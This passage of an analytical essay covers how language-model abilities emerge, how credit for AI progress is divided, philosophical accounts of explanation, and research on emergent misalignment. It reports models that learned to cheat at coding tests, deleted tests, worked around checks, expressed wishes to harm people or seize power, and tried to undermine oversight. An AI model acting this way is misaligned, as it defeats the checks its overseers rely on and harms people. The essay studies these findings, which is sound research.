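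Grokking is a poor model for most of what happens in pretraining, which uses far more data. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on training pairs and new pairs together. Abrupt learning is the closer comparison. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that small networks often develop a partial solution during the plateau, while their outputs are still repetitive. The networks' attention also improved before the loss dropped, and changing the attention directly lengthened or shortened the plateau.

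Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much it draws from that token. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study by Olsson and others of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it, formed at the same time. The timing suggests that induction heads caused the improvement, but timing alone can't establish that.

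### Producing an ability early

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a connection by intervention, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting weights, and each run had saved copies of the model up to step 143,000, mostly 1,000 steps apart.

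The study used four simple tasks: finishing the second copy of a repeated list, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence. A model counted as having an ability if it gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other token. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to finish the repeated list, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

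The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. But the jump alone doesn't show that something inside the model changed suddenly, because the formula that converts a model's internal values into probabilities can turn a steady change in those values into a steep rise in probability.

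The main experiment used activation patching on the attention heads:

1. The researchers took the first saved copy that had the ability and the copy just before it.
2. They gave the later copy a prompt and recorded how each head distributed its attention.
3. They gave the earlier copy the same prompt, but imposed the later copy's attention pattern on one head at a time.
4. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then imposed the patterns of up to 16 top heads together.

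With the attention patterns in place, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. In the repeated-list task, two of the heads in the earlier copy had spread their attention almost evenly. In the later copy, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy, and the task required both.

The experiment shows that the new attention patterns were enough to produce the ability in a network that otherwise lacked it, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than the two appearing at the same time. But the earlier copy was usually only 1,000 steps behind, or 0.7% of the training run. Everything else the ability needed may already have been in place by then, and the same patch might do nothing in a much earlier copy. Attention could also be one of several bottlenecks, which researchers could test by transplanting other parts of the later copy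 and seeing whether any worked equally well.

The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test. When they compared different prompts for one task in the largest model, the lists of the top 16 heads had six in common on average, ranging from two to ten across runs. Chance would give one or two. There seems to be a shared mechanism, but much of what the patch supplied was specific to one prompt.

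To find out why some patterns take so long to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks whose correct patterns they knew. In one task, each output depended on 8 of 16 input bits, and a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Longer inputs made the patterns harder to find, and extra attention heads helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, which would explain why larger models tend to succeed sooner.

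Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. GPT-3 was already over 400 times as large as their largest model. The study's tasks need only one correct token, whereas writing a working program combines many skills. Recent models also owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the study doesn't cover. Attributing GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to sparse attention patterns would be a guess at present.

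### Luck between one model and the next

These differences between runs fit the clusters that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found in small models trained on addition. The paper argues that the probability of learning a skill can rise gradually with size even when performance jumps from one model to the next. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of learning a skill at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the skill appear, a 9% chance of seeing it vanish and a 42% chance of seeing no change.

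The researchers imitated separate training runs by resetting the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and training it further on news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mix of the two. With 5% questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored roughly as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with only 10% questions.

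Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy on average, so this split mostly separates copies that had learned to answer in the required format from copies that hadn't. It still shows that chance alone may explain why one model learned a skill and its predecessor did not.

The evidence in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* is weaker than the agreement between its several measures suggests. In five runs, a model with 3.6 million parameters learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. At around 230 to 250 passes through the text, the average length of its correctly spelled words jumped from about 1.5 letters to 2.5 and its correct words became more evenly spaced, but the loss curve showed no such change.

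These measures all come from the same generated text and depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right. The model also usually wrote the most probable letter, so a tiny change in probability could change a whole word. Gradual improvement on single letters might therefore have changed all the measures at once. Researchers could check this by plotting the probability of each correct letter over the same period. If a sudden change remained, they would also need an intervention to show what caused it.

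*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that emergence comes from the dynamics of highly sensitive nonlinear systems, and that disputes over metrics and thresholds miss this. But these networks are nonlinear at every step of training, so nonlinearity can't explain why an ability appeared at one step rather than another.

### Dividing credit among several changes

A new generation of models usually differs from the last in several ways, and people want to know how much each change contributed. Suppose a model scores 20 on a benchmark. It would score 25 with better training data (change A), 30 with more computing power (change B), and 60 with both.

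| Order of the changes | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 5 | 35 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Each row divides the same 40-point gain. The two changes add a total of 15 points when each is made alone, and the other 25 appear only when both are present. Those 25 points can't be credited to either change alone, just as a loss that either of two missing safeguards would have prevented can't be blamed on only one of them.

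The average in the last row is called the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint gain. Its advantage is that the shares always add up to the total. But it splits the joint 25 points equally by convention, and no experiment could show that this division is right. It can also mislead a developer deciding whether to drop change A, because removing A from the finished model would lose 30 points, not 17.5.

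In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu compared early image classifiers with newer ones and credited 25–70% of the improvement to better algorithms, 30–55% to computing power and 10–30% to data. They used Shapley values to calculate these shares because their formula was nonlinear and didn't give them directly. The ranges are wide partly because the shares depend on which models are compared, since algorithms mattered more in the early years and computing power more in the later ones.

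Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They added a term for the year, so that the same number of parameters and tokens counts for more in a later model. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in computing power contributed even more to the overall improvement than algorithmic progress did. Algorithmic progress here means any improvement over time that more parameters or data don't explain, so the formula doesn't identify which algorithms were responsible.

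In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed algorithms one at a time from small models to find which had made training more efficient. If the separate gains had multiplied, the changes together would have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The changes partly overlapped in what they improved, so combining their separate effects overstates the total gain, whereas in the example above it understates it.

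They also found that an algorithm's value can depend on the amount of computing power. The largest change was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power than LSTMs to reach a modest loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one.

This makes the historical split depend on order too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power used for training grew about ten-million-fold. Together these make about 11.3 factors of ten. If we count the growth in computing power first, algorithms get 4.3 of the 11.3, or 38%. But at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain. If we count algorithms first, at that small scale, they get at most 2 of the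 11.3, or 18%, and computing power gets the rest.

Their reconstruction attributes 88% of the algorithmic gain it covers, measured in factors of ten, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. This figure relies on a very long extrapolation, because their largest network had 29 million parameters. They also don't know what balance developers used in many historical models, so they don't treat the part of the gain attributed to balance as causal evidence.

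A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by training all four versions in the example and publishing all four scores. This is affordable for small models, but the results won't apply to large models if the changes interact differently at that scale.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It rose about 15 points a year after that date, which implies a rate of about 8 points a year before it.

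One proposed explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. The timing fits only roughly, since OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first such model, in September 2024, five months after the trend changed. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because fitting a line with a single bend to scores that jumped in the autumn can place the bend too early. But developers were also changing their data and spending more on computing power, and either could have raised the rate of improvement.

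A simple test is to remove the reasoning models from the data and see whether the trend for the others still bends in 2024. If it does, reasoning can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't, reasoning could still be the whole explanation, but the result may also reflect developers no longer putting their best work into other models.

Training experiments would be better evidence. A developer could take one pretrained model, give one copy reasoning training, and spend the same computing power on improving another copy with older methods. It should then repeat this with a weaker pretrained model from before 2024. If reasoning training helps the newer model far more than the older one, part of the gain comes from combining reasoning training with a stronger pretrained model, so no share of the gain can be correctly assigned to reasoning training alone.

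### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered another explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that progress has sped up because AI systems are helping to create better ones, and that this recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

AI-written code can't explain much of the change in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the code the company merged at a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 and at over 80% in May 2026. If having Claude write that code greatly speeds up progress, Epoch's index should have started rising faster again in 2025 or 2026. But in September 2026, Epoch put the index's rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, with no sign of a second acceleration as large as the one in 2024.

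Two other findings count against a large effect. Anthropic itself found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

None of this excludes a smaller effect. Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.5 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. AI could therefore write most of a company's code and still fall well short of doubling its rate of progress. Progress may also be getting harder and would have slowed down without AI's help, in which case AI would be contributing even though the trend is steady.

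A developer could settle the question by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents, and giving both the same computing budget. It should add up the improvements each group finds, measuring each one by how much it reduces the computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. If Amodei's explanation is right, the teams with agents will find more, and their lead will grow as the agents improve. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms look better simply because their users have more computing power, so the budgets have to be equal. Outsiders can compare companies that adopted agents early with those that adopted them late, but early adopters may also have had more chips and better researchers.

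## Whether general laws of model behaviour are needed

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their incidents without citing any law about how language models behave. Philosophers of history have long argued over whether explaining a single event requires such a law. Salmon describes this as one of the two issues that dominated work on explanation in the decade after 1948. The debate produced a useful distinction between a law existing and anyone being able to state it, so *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) seems too harsh in calling the decades of debate "fruitless".

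### Hempel's explanation sketches

Hempel held that historians, like physicists, explain events by general laws. His example in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) was that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought and sandstorms threatened their living and California seemed to offer a better one. He thought this explanation relied on an unstated law, roughly that people tend to move to regions with better living conditions. Historians rarely state such laws, so Hempel called most of their explanations sketches, which point vaguely to the relevant laws and conditions and need further research to fill them in.

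By this standard, the password gives only a sketch of an explanation for the deleted tests, and a law about when agents tamper with tests might complete it. Looking for that law is useful because it makes the investigator ask whether the agent was stuck and what else had to be true. But the company's reruns had already shown that the deletion depended on the password, and that finding would hold even if no other agent behaved the same way.

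Hempel could reply that the reruns themselves establish a small generalisation about this agent on this task. They do, but it is much narrower than a law about agents.

### Explaining without a law

Dray's best-known counterexample is the claim that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed French interests. The obvious law, that rulers become unpopular when their policies harm their subjects, has many exceptions. A defender of laws can add conditions about the wars, the taxes and the religious persecution, but eventually the "law" applies only to Louis XIV and adds nothing to the original explanation.

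A generalisation about one agent, with one prompt and one log file, can have plenty of evidence behind it, even though it also looks too specific. Louis XIV reigned only once, but a company can run its agent hundreds of times.

Scriven argued that people can be certain of a cause without knowing any law. Someone who knocks a bottle of ink off a desk knows why the carpet is stained, even if they know no physics. If challenged, they need only cite a truism, such as that open ink bottles usually spill when they fall. Truisms describe what normally happens, and people can know them without being able to list the exceptions.

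This argument is weaker for AI incidents, because people learned their truisms from long experience of ink and of one another, not of AI models. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when Anthropic showed it signs that its target was real, though it seems a truism that someone who attacks a target only because they think it is simulated will hesitate at such signs. Investigators need to test a truism about people before they use it to explain a model.

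### A law that nobody has to state

Davidson took a position between Hempel and his critics. In *Causal Relations* (1967), he held that if one event caused another, some law covers the two events, but that people can know the first caused the second without knowing the law. The law may describe the events in different terms from the ones people use to report them. In an earlier example of his, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Laws of physics may connect the wind with the damage, but no law connects page 5 with page 13.

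Similarly, there may be no law about passwords and deleted tests. Nobody can state the underlying law that Davidson believed in for the human case. Engineers can nearly state one for a language model, because the same weights, text and random draws produce the same output, apart from small differences in how chips round numbers. But that regularity covers everything the model writes, so it doesn't identify the password as the cause.

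Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Causality and Determination* (1971) that one event can cause another without any law connecting them. Investigators don't have to settle her dispute with Davidson, since on either view they can establish what caused an incident without stating a law.

### Regularities that hold within limits

Investigators still need some generalisation to work out what would have happened under different conditions, but Woodward's account allows it to be much less general than Hempel's does. Suppose a spring stretches 2 cm for every kilogram hung on it, up to 5 kg. Other springs stretch by different amounts, and this one deforms permanently under a heavier load. But the rule still holds when someone changes the weight between 0 and 5 kg, a property Woodward calls invariance.

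The rule that a spring stretches 2 cm per kilogram explains why the spring has stretched 6 cm under a 3 kg weight, because it also correctly implies that a 1 kg weight would have stretched it only 2 cm. The link between a barometer's reading and the weather can't be used in this way, because moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

Some findings about models are invariant in this sense. When researchers reduced the number of type errors that Kimi K2 Thinking faced, it worked around the check less often. Because the researchers intervened on the number of errors, the result is evidence that the relationship holds under intervention. Even if it holds only for one model and one kind of task, it can explain why the model cut corners on a long list of errors.

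In *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000), Sandra Mitchell proposes dropping the sharp division between laws and accidents and asking instead how stable the conditions behind a generalisation are. Mendel's law of segregation depends on how cells divide, which could have evolved differently but changes so slowly that breeders can rely on the law. The weights of a released model don't change, so a generalisation about its behaviour can be dependable for as long as the company keeps the model and its harness in service, which may be only a few months.

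Many such generalisations include a clause meaning "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). Critics object that this clause makes them empty, since "agents that find passwords misuse them, other things being equal" may mean only that agents do so except when they don't. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey answered in 1995 that the clause is legitimate if each exception has an independent explanation. For example, a transcript can confirm that an agent ignored a password because its task was already finished. But when identical runs differ only by chance, nothing explains the exceptions, and it is more honest to state the generalisation as a probability.

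Knowing the mechanism behind a regularity helps to predict where it will stop holding. An engineer who understands why metal deforms can estimate a spring's limit without breaking it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that mechanistic explanations show how regularities arise from a system's causal structure. They also adopt Mitchell's view that scientists often need several models of one system, each suited to a different purpose.

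### This event, this model and the next model

How general an explanation has to be depends on what people want to do with it. The table uses the invented incident.

| Purpose | What has to hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the agent deleted the tests | The password raises the rate of deletion for this model on this task | Reruns with and without the password |
| Predict whether the same model will do it again | The effect is similar in the tasks and harnesses that customers use | Reruns across many realistic tasks |
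| Predict whether the next model will do it | A certain kind of training produces the tendency | Models trained with and without the suspected ingredient |

Evidence can be good for one purpose and poor for another. If the agent deletes no tests in 200 runs without the password, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 150 deletions in 10,000 jobs. This upper limit applies only to jobs like the one the company tested.

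Predicting the next model's behaviour is harder still. An explanation that cites only the prompt can't explain why Kimi K2.5 often disclosed the surveillance in the funding email and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. The difference must come from something in how the developers built the two models, but Anthropic's inconclusive search of Mythos 5's training shows how hard such causes are to trace. A reliable generalisation about training would help a great deal, and researchers have studied one candidate closely.

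### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. This spread from narrow training on bad behaviour to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

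Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that Betley and colleagues' headline misbehaviour rate of 20% came from eight questions selected afterwards because their results were interesting. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. The effect also depended on the code's stated purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

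Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated this with a second random seed to vary the chance elements of training. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code.

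| Model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

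Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 models show the effect consistently, which probably makes it look rarer than it is. Llama's first result of 0.99 counts as a failure and Qwen3-235B's 1.02 as a success, although the two results are almost the same size. All five models in the upper rows also moved in the same direction both times.

Larger models showed a larger effect (a correlation of 0.67), and only models above 200 billion parameters showed it with both seeds. But this threshold doesn't apply to other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became significantly worse on the same test. Some of that decline is the models doing what they had learned, because the test includes questions about human safety. Even so, insecure code had corrupted only two models in twelve, and a developer who expected the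 same from medical advice would have greatly underestimated its effect.

### What changes the effect

Several groups have looked for the conditions that control emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict it before fine-tuning. The researchers recorded the original model's activations for 822 test prompts and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

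A law should predict effects in advance, but the figure probably overstates how well this method does so. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the network layer that gave the best correlation. For three of their four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leave more room for a harmful answer. The pattern for insecure code doesn't have this weakness.

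They also rewrote training data without changing its content. For example, they turned a piece of bad medical advice into a short program that returned the same advice. Models trained on the code versions misbehaved 52.5% less on average than models trained on the advice or chat versions.

Even the length of the training answers can affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to stop the model misbehaving, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misbehave again. Someone who saw only the first experiment might have concluded that a little good training protects a model from later bad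 training.

Researchers also disagree about when misalignment appears during training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the coding task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew steadily as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning schedule made no meaningful difference at a given loss. The training data may explain the disagreement, since the schedule tests used financial advice rather than code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical tests, misalignment appeared early and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of the skill.

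Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. Part of the misalignment may therefore occur because narrow fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, whatever the examples contain.

### Whether there is one mechanism

A single mechanism behind all these cases would make a law more likely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share a small set of directions in the activations of the original model. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three attention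 heads in the same places in separately fine-tuned models, and their activations could partly replace one another.

Li and colleagues found much less in common between models. The direction that separates bad answers from good ones was similar in a model trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the medical model's direction was unrelated to that of a model trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it misbehave more.

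These results may not conflict. Two datasets can use different directions within one shared set, and Li and colleagues compared only single directions. Researchers could test this by removing the shared set while fine-tuning a model on advice rewritten as code. If the misalignment disappeared in that model too, the case for one mechanism would be much stronger.

### When the bad behaviour is reward hacking

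Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reinforcement learning can have the same effect when models learn to cheat at coding tasks. This finding matters for explaining incidents because developers can reward cheating by accident. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to undermine oversight. *Countdown-Code* (2026) treats the result as evidence that reward hacking comes before broader misalignment.

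Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and, like Anthropic, hinted at ways to cheat. Afterwards they tested the model for misalignment, for example by checking whether it would frame a human trader to get an AI trading programme expanded. Misalignment rose in the runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in those where it never did.

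Jose and Stastny also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had found the same, but Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which inoculation had no measurable benefit.

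Then they put the same message into about 56,000 invented documents and trained the model on those first. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The message had prevented misalignment when it was given in a prompt, but training on the documents made misalignment worse, and the model's statements before it learned to cheat gave no sign that this would happen.

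*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment without removing it, so that it still appears when the context contains a trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise note that suitable prompts can bring it back in inoculated models, and partly in models whose training stopped early.

### A law, a tendency or a list of cases

Emergent misalignment is not currently a law, because nobody can reliably predict whether it will occur with a new model and dataset. Exceptions are too common, and seemingly trivial changes, such as rewriting advice as code, can halve the effect.

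Training a model on bad behaviour makes misbehaviour elsewhere more likely, especially on prompts that resemble the training data. Researchers have produced this effect in several families of models, with supervised examples and with reinforcement learning. They can weaken it by changing the stated purpose of the bad behaviour, and they can partly predict which prompts will trigger it. The effect is therefore best described as a tendency rather than a list of separate cases.

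A tendency like this can suggest an explanation without proving it. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded break-ins, and emergent misalignment makes it plausible that this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. But many models that learn bad behaviour in one area don't show it in other areas. One way to test whether this model did would be to train a comparable model with an inoculation prompt.

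### Prospects for a general theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect researchers to find much better laws. They point out that engineers know the equations that govern training and can measure every weight. They cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and empirical regularities such as scaling laws. They also cite methods for carrying settings from small models to large ones, and similarities between networks built and trained differently.

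One example of a good law of training concerns gradient descent, which reduces a network's loss in steps whose size depends on the learning rate, η. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With h = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further away. The boundary between the two cases is h = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Researchers later explained why it stops rising and predicted the path of training closely, but nobody has fully extended this to the methods used to train large models.

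This law is precise, holds for several kinds of network and has been derived, but it describes curvature rather than behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They place their theory furthest from psychology. They also concede that most large-scale measurements of networks follow no simple law, or don't seem to until plotted against the right quantity.

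The case against general laws is that behaviour depends too heavily on the details of training. Answer length and data format both changed the results on emergent misalignment, and much earlier training can too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with a normal and a misaligned version. As the share of misaligned data in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, later misalignment on a hard task spread more to other tasks. The change on those other tasks rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 of the change on the hard task itself. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning because of pretraining data that no outsider has seen. Zhao describes the existing theories as partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions, which suggests a collection of partial theories rather than a single one.

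A system can be sensitive to detail and still follow laws. The weather is extremely sensitive to small disturbances, but it follows the laws of physics, and forecasters with good measurements can predict it well for several days. Li and colleagues' distance measure is a modest step in the same direction, because researchers can use it to calculate dependence on the training data.

We therefore seem unlikely to find laws that predict behaviour from a model's size or type alone, but laws that use the training data as an input might realistically be found. Investigators would need to know what a model was trained on to apply them, and only the developer has that information for most leading models.
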